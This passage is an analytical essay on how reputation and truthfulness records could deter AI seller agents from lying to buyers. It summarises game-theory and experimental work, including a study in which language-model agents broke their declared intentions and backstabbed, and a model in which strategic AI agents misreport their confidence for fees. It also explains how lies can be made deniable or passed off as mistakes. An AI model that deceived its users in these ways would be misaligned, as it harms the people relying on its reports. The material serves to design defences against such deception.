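Some of this trouble arises because the donation game has only one way to behave badly, so refusing to help a cheat looks the same as cheating. A market need not have this problem, since declining an order is easy to tell apart from lying about stock. If agents punish liars by refusing to trade with them, and the record of truthfulness contains only claims and whether they proved true, Dogwood has no reason to mark down Cedar in week 2, and the feud stops there. Ash still loses Cedar's business unfairly. The record would also do nothing about agents that refuse to deal for bad reasons,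 but a reputation for truthfulness doesn't have to cover that.

### Forgiving at random

In a two-agent relationship, a buyer can safely excuse a limited share of false claims at random. Schmid, Shati and colleagues tried the same idea with the leading eight in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021). In one version, observers judged a player good 5% of the time when they would normally have judged it bad.

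Generosity made matters worse. With errors but no generosity, followers of L1 thought badly of each other 11.6% of the time, more than twice the 5% error rate, because the first disagreements led to others. Generosity raised that figure to 12.5%. It also raised how often followers thought well of constant defectors, from 7.5% to 13.9%. An observer who forgives a defector helps it, and then thinks badly of other followers who still refuse to help it.

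In the second version, players formed opinions as before but occasionally helped someone they considered bad. Followers of L1 then thought badly of each other slightly less often, 10.9% of the time, and were no more likely to think well of defectors. This generosity helped a few norms but never produced full cooperation. The lesson for a buyer's agent is to record the false claim accurately and limit any leniency to the decision about whether to place the next order.

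### Graded scores

In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) replaced the labels "good" and "bad" with a score, for example from −5 to 5. An observer adds a point for each action it approves of, subtracts one for each action it disapproves of, and treats anyone with a score of zero or more as good. An agent with the top score therefore loses its good standing only after six bad marks in a row, and a single mistake rarely changes how an observer behaves.

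With this change, cooperation rates were well above 75% under four of the leading eight norms, even when observers misread 10% of actions. Populations were also more likely to recover from a single disagreement, and did so in fewer steps. Constant defectors became easier to identify, because their scores soon fell to the minimum and an occasional mistake in their favour wasn't enough to give them a good reputation.

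Graded scores would greatly help a seller that mixes lies with true statements. Suppose buyers discover every false claim. If only the last claim counts, an honest agent that errs at random in 24% of its claims spends 24% of its time in bad standing. On the scale from −5 to 5, it spends about 0.1% of its time there. But for a seller that makes false claims a third of the time, on purpose or not, the figure also falls, from 33% to about 1.5%. A seller that alternates between one lie and one true claim never loses its good standing if it starts at the top of the scale.

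When the score rises and falls by equal steps, it mainly shows whether an agent's claims are false more than half the time, which is a very low standard for stock figures. A registry could instead subtract nine points for a false claim and add one for a true one, on a suitably wider scale. This would move the dividing line from 50% to 10% and catch more liars, but it would also condemn honest agents whose models err more than 10% of the time. The results of Schmid and colleagues apply to equal steps.

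### Several observations and a tolerated number of bad ones

An observer can also wait until it has seen several actions and ignore a limited number of bad ones. The following table shows the effect if each observer sees its own sample of actions and misreads one action in ten. The constant liar lies every time, and the occasional liar lies half the time.

| Rule | Honest agent judged bad | Two observers disagree about honest agent | Constant liar judged good | Occasional liar judged good |
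|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action, none forgiven | 10% | 18% | 10% | 50% |
| Two actions, one forgiven | 1% | 2% | 19% | 75% |
| Three actions, one forgiven | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 50% |
| Five actions, two forgiven | 0.9% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 50% |

Looking twice and forgiving once almost eliminates disagreement about the honest agent, which matters most for preventing feuds, but it also helps both kinds of liar. Looking at three or five actions protects the honest agent without helping the constant liar, and the occasional liar does the same as under the strictest rule. However, the observer has to wait longer before judging anyone.

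These figures assume that the mistakes are independent. If all the observers rely on the same faulty delivery log, five observations may all contain the same mistake.

### Combining reputation with experience

*Reputation or personal experience?*, a 2026 first-hand account of a simulation study, describes a rule called tolerant integrated reciprocity. Under this rule, an agent refuses to cooperate only if the other party has defected against it before and has a bad reputation. If personal experience and reputation are each wrong about an honest agent 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time.

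The simulations covered a wide range of social norms and included errors both in behaviour and in judging reputations. The rule maintained cooperation under more norms than strategies based on reputation alone did, particularly when errors were common. It worked best with the norm called Standing, under which refusing to cooperate with a player is wrong only if that player has a good reputation.

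The account reports that the rule still rejects partners when both signals are bad, but it includes no test against a liar that chooses its victims. Such a seller could deceive every buyer in a market of 50 at least once, because a buyer with no bad experience of its own ignores the seller's reputation. The seller could also treat nine large customers honestly and cheat a tenth. The nine would keep dealing with it because their own experience is good. The tenth would know it had been cheated, but under the rule it would keep dealing too, because the seller's reputation is mostly good. A buyer's agent that used the rule would need exceptions for large first orders and for repeated losses.

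### A truthfulness record among language-model agents

The players in these simulations follow fixed rules. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) instead used agents that run on a language model. Twenty agents, all using GPT-5-mini, managed factories and armies for up to 40 turns and drew on a shared biosphere, whose collapse would end the game for everyone. Each agent had about five neighbours and could tell them whether it planned to attack in the next turn, and whom. In half the set-ups, the prompt also summarised how consistently each neighbour's past declarations had matched its actions.

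Agents acted against their declarations 44% of the time when the prompt did not mention lying, and 65% of the time when it permitted lying. The record barely changed the overall rate, but it did reduce what the paper calls backstabbing, in which an agent promises peace and then attacks. Backstabbing had never made up more than about 2% of declarations.

The paper counts every mismatch between a declaration and the next action as a lie. An agent that announced an attack and then changed its mind because the target had acquired a larger army would count as a liar, even if it had meant to attack when it made the announcement. The record that neighbours saw therefore mixed deception with changes of plan, and because mismatches were so common, neighbours may have learned little from it about whom to trust.

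The agents preserved more of the biosphere when they could see the record. The share remaining at the end rose from 40% to 54% without permission to lie, and from 46% to 61% with it. More agents also survived. But permission to lie had similar benefits, so greater honesty probably doesn't explain the gains. Bhandary and colleagues tested only one small model, in a game about war and scarce resources. A commercial market might give agents stronger reasons to protect a good record.

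### What a registry should do with missing information

A registry could prevent many disagreements by showing everyone the same assessment, but it needs a rule for claims that nobody checked. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) compares two kinds of gap in reputation information under public assessment.

In the first, observers miss some actions, and the donor's reputation stays as it was. This doesn't change the conditions under which cooperation is stable. If the registry checks only half of a seller's claims, a lie is half as likely to earn a bad mark, but the mark lasts twice as long on average before another check replaces it. The two effects cancel, at least for agents that care as much about later rounds as about the next one.

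In the second, the registry sometimes can't supply a reputation, and full cooperation requires players to treat unknown agents as good. If q is the chance that a reputation is available, b the benefit of being helped and k the cost of helping, cooperation is worthwhile only when qb > k. When half the reputations are missing, the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Kim and Murase find that letting players punish those with bad reputations, at a cost to themselves, can make cooperation stable over a wider range of conditions.

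The same reasoning suggests that a registry should leave unchecked claims out of the record. If it counted them as true, a lie would be less likely to damage the seller's reputation, and nothing would offset that. If only half the claims were checked, the benefit would then have to be more than twice the cost, just as when half the reputations are missing.

Trusting unknown agents also gives a liar a reason to come back under a new name. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed registry that makes this harder by issuing each agent a certificate and requiring it to sign its records. The signatures show who submitted a record, but not whether it is true.

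### Do agent registries separate incapacity from dishonesty?

Hu and colleagues' design doesn't separate dishonesty from other failures. It combines completion rate, timeliness, contribution of resources and consistency of submitted records into one weighted score, so a slow but honest agent can end up with the same score as a fast and dishonest one. The paper names hallucination as an example of malicious behaviour. In disputes, an automated procedure can find a violation whenever an agent's answer doesn't match the output of a tool it used. If a seller's agent opened a stock file that listed 12 items and reported 40, it would break this rule whether it lied or misread the number.

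The paper recognises that hallucinations can make an agent deviate without meaning to disrupt, and its score takes account of recent performance partly for this reason. But the experiments measure only how well the system detects six kinds of attack, including impersonation and collusion, and how quickly it processes records, not how often it penalises an honest agent for a hallucination. The system's logs could help here, since they include the agent's prompts, tool calls and responses. They might show that the query to the stock file came back empty, which would make a hallucination more likely, or that the agent had received the correct figure.

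Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, come closer to a separation. In their design, which they have not yet tested, each agent has a separate reputation card for each type of work. Every entry records the outcome, how rigorous the check was and, in a separate field, any problem with the agent's integrity. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but its ten security audits have passed only automated checks. Another has completed 30 security audits with an 85% success rate under expert review. The registry ranks the second agent higher for a security audit, because success at debugging is weak evidence of skill at auditing.

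A buyer could use such cards to see that a seller's agent is reliable about delivery dates but often wrong about stock. But the design also requires agents to deposit collateral, and they can lose part of it for poor performance. The integrity field includes financial penalties, as well as disputes and reversed decisions. An agent that honestly gave a wrong stock figure could therefore lose collateral and have the loss recorded as an integrity problem. Chishti and colleagues could avoid this by keeping performance penalties out of the integrity field, but someone would still have to decide which false claims were dishonest.

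## The financial adviser whose lies pass for mistakes

A buyer can learn from a false claim without deciding whether it was a lie. The buyer only needs to estimate how much more often a dishonest seller would make false claims than an honest one, and adjust its trust to match. Economists developed this reasoning to study advisers, such as a market commentator who may secretly profit when clients follow his bad advice.

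### An adviser who knows the truth

Sobel published the basic model in 1985. An adviser and a listener meet repeatedly, and in each period the world is in one of two states. For example, a share will either rise or fall. Only the adviser knows which. He makes a report, and the listener acts on it and then learns the truth. The listener doesn't know whose side the adviser is on. As Morris explains in *Political Correctness* (2001), an honest adviser in this model always tells the truth, while a dishonest one has interests directly opposed to the listener's.

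The honest adviser never errs, so a single false report proves that an adviser is dishonest, and the listener ignores him from then on. A dishonest adviser therefore has to choose when to lie and lose his reputation.

Suppose there are only two decisions, the two states are equally likely each time, and the listener starts out 80% sure that the adviser is honest. The listener picks a number between 0 and 1 to show how strongly it backs one of the states, and loses the square of its distance from the truth. Whatever it loses, the dishonest adviser gains. At the second decision he has no future to protect, so he lies. At the first, let p be the probability that the listener gives to his report being true, and let w be the importance of the second decision relative to the first. Lying instead of telling the truth gains him p² − (1 − p)², or 2p − 1, straight away. Telling the truth raises the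 listener's belief in his honesty to 0.8/p, which makes the later lie worth w(0.8/p)². If he has already lied, he gets only w/4 later, because the listener ignores him and stays at one half. He is indifferent when

2p − 1 = w((0.8/p)² − ¼).

If the second decision matters at least 2.56 times as much as the first, he tells the truth first and lies second. If it matters less than 0.8 times as much, he lies at once. If the two matter equally, he randomises, telling the truth about 17% of the time.

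If a dishonest adviser is certain to tell the truth at first, his report does not improve the listener's opinion of him, because an honest adviser would have made the same report. Similarly, a seller's perfect record on ordinary orders may be no evidence that it will be truthful about an order three times as large.

### An adviser who is sometimes wrong

Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to advisers whose private information is sometimes wrong, such as company insiders and market gurus whose announcements can move prices. They found that an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully exposed, because the public has trouble telling a misleading forecast from an honest mistake.

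Suppose the adviser's information is right 90% of the time. An honest adviser passes it on. A dishonest adviser has equally good information but reports the opposite when he lies. His lies are therefore wrong 90% of the time, compared with 10% for honest reports. A lie is nine times as likely to be wrong as an honest report, so the likelihood ratio, l, is 9.

A dishonest adviser need not lie every time, though. If he lies in a share f of his calls, he makes wrong calls

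1 + f(l − 1)

times as often as an honest adviser does, and each wrong call divides the listener's odds on his honesty by this number. A belief of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If dishonest advisers always lie, one wrong call cuts the odds to 4 to 9, a belief of 31%. If they lie one time in ten, it cuts them only to 4 to 1.8, or 69%. In Sobel's model, with no errors, belief would fall to zero in both cases.

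The next table assumes that the listener starts at 80% and knows how often dishonest advisers lie. The last two columns show a dishonest adviser whose calls are wrong at exactly his average rate.

| Dishonest adviser lies | His wrong calls | Belief after one wrong call | Right calls needed to return to 80% | Calls before belief falls to 50% | Lies told by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 90% | 31% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
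| one time in four | 30% | 57% | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| one time in ten | 18% | 69% | 7 | 47 | 5 |
| one time in a hundred | 10.8% | 79% | 9 | about 4,000 | 40 |

Trust returns slowly when lying is rare because a right call is weak evidence of honesty. An adviser who lies one time in ten is right 82% of the time, so a right call raises the odds that he is honest by less than a tenth. But he also has less trust to regain, since one lie lowers the listener's belief in his honesty by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with about 53 if the listener expected every dishonest adviser to lie constantly.

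How much a lie damages an adviser's reputation also depends on how accurate the adviser is supposed to be. Suppose a buyer is 80% sure that an agent is honest, and a dishonest agent would lie one time in ten. A wrong claim cuts the buyer's belief to 27% if honest agents err in 1% of their claims, but only to 77% if they err in 24%. A seller who wanted lies to pass for mistakes would therefore do better with a less accurate language model, as long as buyers expected honest sellers to use equally inaccurate ones.

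A dishonest adviser with imperfect information who thinks this through will sometimes lie, however much he values the future. If listeners expected no lies from him, they would put every wrong call down to bad luck, and lying wouldn't hurt his reputation. But he won't lie too often, because wrong calls would then count heavily against him. In the two-decision example, suppose the second decision matters three times as much as the first. An adviser with perfect information would tell the truth on the first decision, while one whose information is right 90% of the time would lie about one time in four. For him to lie only one time in ten, the second decision would have to matter about 6.4 times as much as the first.

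How often a dishonest adviser lies also depends on his current reputation. Morris points out that a single report hardly changes a very good or very bad reputation, so the adviser lies most at those two extremes. He tells the truth more often in the middle, where he has the most to gain from being believed later. A buyer's agent would therefore be unwise to stop checking a seller just because it has an excellent record.

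Benabou and Laroque conclude that when truthfulness is hard to verify, regulators may need to restrict trading by insiders. This removes some of the profit from lying without requiring anyone to detect lies. A buyer could do something similar by getting inventory figures from a warehouse operator that earns the same fee whether or not the order goes through.

### How long a false reputation lasts

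A dishonest adviser can't pretend to be honest forever. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) studied players whose behaviour others can observe only through imperfect public signals. They proved that such a player cannot permanently maintain a reputation for behaviour that would not be credible if everyone knew what kind of player it was. Roughly, this is because if listeners became almost certain of an adviser's honesty, one more wrong call would barely change their minds. An opportunist would then start lying again, and eventually his wrong calls would become too frequent to put down to chance.

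This result holds in the long run, which can be very long. In the table, an adviser who makes one call a week and lies one time in ten keeps the listener's belief above 50% for most of a year. If he lies one time in a hundred, it stays there for more than 75 years. He also tells about 40 lies in that time, compared with 5 for the more frequent liar, because the evidence in each call shrinks roughly with the square of the lying rate. A seller that wants its profits soon would lie more often, but few trading relationships last long enough to expose a seller willing to wait that long between lies.

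If a buyer dropped advisers sooner, it would also drop some honest ones. Suppose it drops an adviser once its belief in his honesty falls to 50%. The odds against an honest adviser start at 1 to 4 and do not rise on average, so the buyer will drop at most a quarter of honest advisers, however long the relationship lasts. If it waits until belief falls to 20%, it will drop at most one honest adviser in sixteen, but the adviser who lies one time in ten will last for about 94 calls instead of 47.

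### Promises that circumstances can break

An honest firm can also benefit from noise. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, consider a patient firm that sells to a long series of one-time customers. Before each sale, the firm privately learns its production cost and announces whether it will supply high or low quality. The customer then decides whether to trust it. Later customers see whether the firm kept its word. An honest firm chooses what to announce but always keeps its word, while an opportunistic firm can break it.

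In their example, supplying high quality to a trusting customer earns the firm 1 point when production is cheap and loses it 1 point when production is expensive. If production is cheap three quarters of the time, a firm with a reputation for always supplying high quality may average only 0.5 points a period, because it has to supply high quality even at a loss. A firm with a reputation for honesty can promise high quality when production is cheap and admit to low quality when it is expensive. The customer stays away when the firm admits to low quality, so the firm earns nothing in those periods and averages 0.75 points overall.

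Honesty alone does not guarantee this. Suppose customers take a promise of high quality as a sign that a firm is a cheat. An honest firm would not be trusted if it made the promise, so it announces low quality instead. Since no honest firm ever makes the promise, customers never find out that they were wrong. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this can be an equilibrium in which the firm earns nothing, provided the firm can always choose freely between high and low quality.

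The bad equilibrium disappears when the firm occasionally has no choice of quality. An inspection may force it to supply high quality, or illness may prevent it from doing so. An honest firm then sometimes has to promise high quality, so customers can no longer treat the promise as proof of cheating. Each time the firm keeps its word to a customer who doubted it, its reputation improves, and only a limited number of customers can keep doubting it. If each quality is the only one available in 1% of periods, a sufficiently patient firm can count on at least 0.725 points a period in every equilibrium.

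The theorem requires the public record to show whether the firm kept its promises but not what they were, though it still holds if each customer can look up the details of a limited number of past promises. A registry for AI sellers that published every claim in full would not meet this condition.

In the basic version, an honest firm never breaks its word. Fudenberg and colleagues also consider a firm that makes promises before it knows what it can deliver, which is closer to a seller's agent quoting a delivery date. An honest firm will then sometimes fail to keep a promise through no fault of its own, and its reputation may decline. The guarantee still holds if firms occasionally make each possible promise by accident and involuntary failures are even rarer than these accidents. An agent that gets 7% of its delivery dates wrong would be unlikely to meet this demanding condition.

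### When even the more honest sellers lie

The honest advisers and firms in these models never lie on purpose. In *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, Pei (2020) instead assumes that senders differ in how much they dislike lying. In a simple example, a seller's goods are worth buying in 30% of weeks, and each week it tells a new buyer whether they are good. The buyer gains 1 point by ordering when the goods are good and loses 1 by ordering when they are bad. The seller earns 1 point from any order, minus c points if its claim is false. Only the seller knows c, which is always below 1, so any seller would lie to a buyer who simply took its word. Buyers can see all past claims and whether they were true.

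If buyers knew the seller's c, the most it could earn on average would be 0.3 points a week, no more than it would earn by always telling the truth. When c is hidden, a patient seller can earn up to about

h(1 + (C − c)/(2h + C(1 − 2h))),

where h is the share of good weeks and C is the highest lying cost that buyers think possible. If h is 0.3 and C is 0.9, a seller with a cost of 0.2 can earn about 0.52. The seller with the highest cost still earns only 0.3.

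In Pei's model, nobody makes mistakes and buyers eventually learn of every lie, yet sellers can still gain by lying. In Sobel's model, one lie ruins an adviser because an honest adviser would never lie. In Pei's equilibrium, sellers with the highest cost sometimes lie too, so a lie lowers a seller's reputation without destroying it. The seller can rebuild its reputation by telling the truth for a while and then lie again. Buyers may therefore be lenient because they have a low opinion of sellers in general, even when there are no errors to excuse.

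As C approaches 1, the seller's best payoff approaches what it would earn if it could commit to lying in only about 43% of bad weeks. At that rate, a claim that the goods are good is true half the time, so the buyer gains nothing on average by acting on it.

Pei finds that the liars' profits can fall if some sellers dislike lying so much that they would never find it worthwhile, even though the presence of such sellers might be expected to increase buyers' trust, and so those profits, further. Sellers who dislike lying slightly less can now do better by imitating the most scrupulous ones, so they lie less often. The other sellers then have fewer occasions to lie without standing out.

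### The honest adviser who fears looking biased

A dishonest adviser in Sobel's model always wants the listener to be wrong, whereas a salesman usually wants the listener to buy, whether or not that is the right choice. Morris shows that when dishonest advisers always favor the same answer, this can lead an honest adviser to lie.

His adviser has imperfect information about which of two states is true. A good adviser wants what the listener wants. A biased adviser wants the listener to think one state more likely regardless of the facts, as a broker might if she had surplus shares to sell. Suppose her information is right 90% of the time, the share is equally likely to rise or fall, and the client begins 80% sure that she is good. Good advisers report what they know, and biased ones always say "buy". The client's belief that she is good then changes as follows.

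| Advice | Share rises | Share falls |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy" | 78% | 29% |
| "Don't buy" | 100% | 100% |

Even a correct recommendation to buy lowers her reputation, because a biased adviser would certainly have made it and a good adviser might not have. Advising against the share raises her reputation even if the advice turns out to be wrong. So a good adviser who expects the share to rise has a reason to hide it, even if she cares about her reputation only because she wants the client to listen to her in future. In an earlier draft, Morris (1997) gives the example of an investment adviser who doesn't recommend profitable trades because she wants to protect her reputation. The draft also finds that doubts about an adviser's competence can lead her to suppress surprising news.

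If the good adviser cares enough about future decisions, the client learns nothing from either kind of adviser in the first period. The good adviser says "don't buy" more often to set herself apart from biased advisers. The client then learns less from this advice, so she loses less by giving it falsely, and she gives it more often still. Saying "buy" now damages the biased adviser's reputation more and persuades the client less, so she too has less reason to say it. In the end, both kinds of adviser give the same advice and the client ignores it.

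Reputation can still lead biased advisers in this model to give less biased advice, and it helps the client learn which kind of adviser they have. Whether these benefits outweigh the loss of honest advice depends on the stakes. If the first decision matters more to the client than the second, there is an equilibrium in which a good adviser always tells the truth, and keeping track of reputations makes the client better off. The worst losses occur when the current decision is relatively unimportant.

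A sourcing agent that recommends suppliers to the buyer's agent could face the same problem. If some sourcing agents secretly favour one large supplier, an honest one may avoid recommending that supplier even when its offer is the best. A strict rule against apparent bias would make this worse. The opposite distortion can also occur. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that unbiased experts sometimes deliberately take the suspect position for the sake of their reputations.

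If dishonest advisers want the listener to be wrong, as both Sobel and Benabou and Laroque assume, telling the truth doesn't hurt an honest adviser's reputation, so she can always do it. She can also always tell the truth if she values doing so enough for its own sake. Morris also notes that reputation can enforce honesty if the adviser can prove afterwards what she knew. A seller's agent that quotes a dated stock file could do this, but one that uses scattered reports to estimate when a carrier will arrive may have no such proof.

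## The Announcement Game: reputation and lies that cannot be exposed

A dishonest adviser may be able to tell only deniable lies, which no later observation can reveal as lies, instead of passing his lies off as mistakes. Where such lies are available, a seller may have a clean record only because it chose its lies carefully.

Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, tested this on 162 people, mostly students, at a laboratory in Lyon. The figures below come from their discussion paper. *Management Science* published a revised version under the same title in 2023, and the conclusion in its abstract is the same: people with a reputation to protect "simply hide their lies better".

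### Three cards and one draw

Half the participants played project managers and half played investors. In each round of the Announcement Game, a manager looked at three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and announced to an investor how many stars there were. The investor then decided whether to invest 100 tokens. The computer drew one of the three cards at random and showed it to both players. An investor who had invested ended the round with 300 tokens if the card had a star and 30 if it was blank, while one who had not kept the 100. The manager earned 30 tokens, plus another 200 if the investor invested, whatever the card showed.

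Managers therefore always wanted the investment, and investors never learned how many stars there really were. If a manager announced three stars, every card had to show one, so a blank card proved that he had lied. If he announced two, one of the three cards had to be blank, so neither a star nor a blank could prove that he had lied. Similarly, one late delivery disproves a seller's claim that all its deliveries arrive on time, but not a claim that two thirds do.

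In one version of the game, the computer put managers and investors in new pairs every round, so no manager could build a reputation with a particular investor. In the other, the same two people stayed together for all 27 rounds. Participants knew only that there would be between 20 and 40 rounds. Reputation here means only this fixed pairing, since investors could not warn each other.

### Which lies disappeared

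The next table shows how often managers told each kind of lie when their cards made it possible. It covers only managers who lied at least once (35 of the 42 in reshuffled pairs and 38 of the 39 in fixed pairs).

| Lie | Chance that the draw exposes it | Reshuffled pairs | Fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stars announced, none seen | certain | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| Three announced, one seen | 2/3 | 30.7% | 2.5% |
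| Three announced, two seen | 1/3 | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| Deniable: two announced with none or one seen, or one announced with none seen | none | 52.1% | 46.7% |

Reputation nearly eliminated the riskiest lies and more than halved the least risky of the detectable ones. The small drop in deniable lies could easily be due to chance. If we include the managers who never lied, deniable lies were slightly more common in fixed pairs, at 45.5% compared with 43.4%.

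Tergiman and Villeval also found that, among managers who lied at all, the share who announced three stars truthfully and told only deniable lies rose from 8.6% in reshuffled pairs to 47.4% in fixed pairs. This rise does not by itself show that reputation led managers to tell deniable lies more often, because the share would also have risen if they had told as many deniable lies as before and given up the others.

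The overall figures fit that second description better. Untrue announcements of all kinds fell from 50.4% in reshuffled pairs to 30.5% in fixed pairs. Weighting the published rates by the odds of each hand gives a rough breakdown. Out of 100 announcements, managers in reshuffled pairs told about 26 lies that a draw could expose and 22 deniable ones. In fixed pairs, they told about 7 and 23. The remaining false announcements understated the number of stars. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from a drop in detectable lies.

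In fixed pairs, managers who saw one star announced three stars, a detectable lie, 2.5% of the time instead of 25.6%, and they told the truth 50.3% of the time instead of 28.0%. Their announcements of two stars, a deniable lie, hardly changed (46.3% instead of 44.4%). Tergiman and Villeval describe managers as substituting deniable lies for detectable ones. Some may have done so while others moved from deniable lies to the truth, and the averages can't rule this out. On balance, though, truthful announcements replaced the detectable lies.

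Some of this honesty wore off. In fixed pairs, managers who lied at some point took 35.9% of their chances to tell a deniable lie in the first nine rounds and 55.2% in the last nine, close to the 58.0% in reshuffled pairs.

### What investors punished

Managers in fixed pairs had good reason to avoid exposure. Investors invested in the next round 16.0% of the time after a draw exposed a lie, compared with 63.0% after a blank card that exposed no lie, so they were reacting to the lie and not just to a bad result. In reshuffled pairs, where the next manager was usually someone else, the rates were 53.5% and 62.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

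The 16.0% is based on few people, because only 13 managers in fixed pairs were ever caught. Punishing them was also expensive. Investing with no information returned 165 tokens on average, so refusing to deal with a known liar typically cost an investor 65 tokens a round.

Deniable lies did leave some evidence. If a manager announces two stars whenever he has fewer than three, a blank card will follow 57% of his two-star announcements, compared with 33% of an honest manager's. He will also never announce fewer than two stars, which an honest manager has to do half the time. An honest manager has less than a 1% chance of going seven rounds without a low announcement, so an investor who kept count could become suspicious of this liar quite soon.

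The managers in the experiment were less blatant. Tergiman and Villeval measured how far each manager's announcements departed from the expected distribution, and how often a blank card had followed a two-star announcement. Neither measure had a statistically significant effect on whether investors in fixed pairs believed the next two-star announcement, but the manager having once been caught in a lie did.

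Investors seem instead to have become more sceptical of two-star announcements in general. In fixed pairs they invested after 72.6% of them, and the rate fell as the game went on. Before the main game, 97.4% of the same people invested when a computer that always told the truth reported two stars. By the rough weighting used above, about 60% of two-star announcements in fixed pairs were true, so some scepticism was reasonable. But investors who doubt all two-star announcements will also turn away some honest managers who really have two stars.

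### Who gained

In fixed pairs, managers who told only deniable lies earned 202.6 tokens a round on average, while other managers who lied earned 172.1. The difference appeared only after the first nine rounds. In reshuffled pairs, telling only deniable lies brought no significant advantage. Managers chose their own strategies, so those who told only deniable lies may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their earnings.

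Investors earned 154.5 tokens a round in fixed pairs and 152.3 in reshuffled pairs, which is no real difference despite the large fall in lying. Tergiman and Villeval estimate that investors in fixed pairs would have earned 164.5 if they had known the truth. In another version, 72 new participants played in fixed pairs and managers could not make announcements. Investors in that version earned only 137.4. So announcements helped investors even though almost a third were false, mainly because investors could believe a manager who admitted to having few stars. A buyer's agent would probably do worse if it ignored every claim by a seller that it couldn't check.

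### Competition and later experiments

The Lyon experiment also tested whether competition would do better than reputation alone. In an earlier version of the paper, Tergiman and Villeval (2019) report sessions in which two managers competed for each investor, with 117 people in reshuffled groups and another 117 in fixed ones. The results were much the same as with pairs. When managers saw no stars, those who lied at least once in the game announced three stars 30.8% of the time in reshuffled groups and 2.0% in fixed groups. In both kinds of group, they told a deniable lie about 51% of the time when they had the chance. The share who told only deniable lies was 1.4% in reshuffled groups and 40.3% in fixed ones.

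Competition by itself didn't reduce any kind of lie, but it let investors punish a liar without giving up the chance to invest. After exposing a lie in a fixed group, investors switched to the other manager 53.0% of the time, stayed out 37.0% and invested with the liar again 10.0%. Similarly, a buyer with a second supplier can punish a lie without running short of stock.

Tergiman and Villeval also report that their conclusions held when the game had no fixed end. These sessions used new participants, but the same researchers ran them with much the same game, so they are weaker support than an independent replication would be. None of the later papers listed in the IDEAS database as citing their study is described as a replication in its title. Some address possible remedies, such as Babin and Chauhan's *Show no quarter* (2023), which is about using honesty oaths to combat plausible lies.

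### From card draws to AI sellers

Investing was a good bet in this game whatever the manager announced, unless he announced no stars and investors believed him. Even with one star, investing returned 120 tokens on average, compared with 100 for staying out. Most participants still refused to invest when they knew there was only one star, presumably because they disliked the risk. A manager who announced two stars when there was only one could tell himself that he was helping a timid investor. He had no such excuse when there were no stars, because anyone who invested was certain to lose 70 tokens.

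Tergiman and Villeval argue that at most 15% of liars in reshuffled pairs could have meant well, since 85.3% of them also lied when they had no stars. In fixed pairs only 63.9% did, so up to 36% could have meant well. If lies had usually cost investors money, more managers might have refused to tell them. Tergiman and Villeval think this could reduce detectable lies more than deniable ones, but they didn't test it.

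The game also made checking unusually easy. Investors saw a card even when they hadn't invested, whereas a buyer who places no order may never find out whether the stock was there. The participants were also people, and many of them told the truth when a lie would have been safe. Managers in fixed pairs who had no stars admitted it 57.2% of the time. An AI agent might be more or less honest than that, depending on how its developer trained it and what its principal told it to do.

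The game differs most from the buyer's problem in the source of its noise. All of the noise came from the draw of the card, because managers could see their own cards without error. Investors could therefore treat a blank card after a three-star announcement as proof of a lie, whereas a bad result in the experiments on noisy cooperation could be an accident.

Suppose the manager is an honest AI agent that misreads two stars as three 7% of the time and makes no other mistakes. Over 27 rounds, it has a 21% chance of making at least one three-star announcement that a blank card then disproves. The chance would be 43% for a manager who deliberately turned two stars into three at the 16.7% rate seen in fixed pairs and told no other detectable lies. An investor who stopped dealing with anyone after one disproved announcement would therefore drop about a fifth of these honest agents and still keep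 more than half of the liars. If managers can misread their own cards, a disproved three-star announcement is evidence of a lie but not proof.

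## The Confidence Game: an AI agent whose honesty and ability are both unknown

An investor facing such a manager would have to judge both whether he is honest and how well he reads his cards. A buyer has the same difficulty with an AI seller, and it gets worse if the seller can choose how confident to sound.

Suppose the buyer's agent needs 40 units by Friday and asks the seller's agent how sure it is that it can deliver. If the answer is confident, the buyer's agent orders. If not, it buys from a more expensive supplier that never fails, and never learns whether the seller would have delivered. *The Confidence Game*, an October 2026 preprint by Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, models a situation of this kind.

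### How the game works

A user has a task that is worth 1 point to her. She can do it herself, which always works but costs 0.50 in effort, or delegate it to an AI agent for a fee of 0.10. She owes the fee even if the agent fails, so delegating pays only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. (These numbers, and the ones below, are the settings of the paper's experiments.)

The agent knows its exact chance of success, which is 85% on an easy task and 15% on a hard one, and it reports one of these two figures to the user. An able agent gets easy tasks 80% of the time, and a less able one gets them 20% of the time. An honest agent reports the true figure, while a strategic agent reports whichever figure will earn it more in fees over two rounds. The user doesn't know whether her agent is honest or how able it is, and she sees how a task turned out only if she delegated it.

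The agent's reputation consists of the user's belief in its honesty and her belief in its ability, so a failure after a high report can change both.

Arghal and colleagues combine the two in a trust index. Suppose that strategic agents always report high. The index is then the odds that a high report comes from an easy task and not from a strategic agent bluffing about a hard one. Before the first round it equals

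A / ((1 − h)(1 − A)),

where h is the user's belief that the agent is honest and A is the chance she gives to its next task being easy. If she is 70% sure that it is honest and thinks it equally likely to be able or not, A is 50% and the index is 3.3. She will act on a high report as long as the index is at least 1.8, because odds of 1.8 to 1 on an easy task mean a 60% chance of success.

### Why honest reporting breaks down

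Arghal and colleagues prove that, in equilibrium, strategic agents do not report honestly in either round. In the second round they have no future business to protect, so they lose nothing by giving a high report. The proof for the first round is longer. The next table shows what the user comes to believe if she starts 70% sure of the agent's honesty and 50% sure of its ability.

| What the user sees | Expecting truthful reports: honest | able | Expecting strategic agents always to report high: honest | able |
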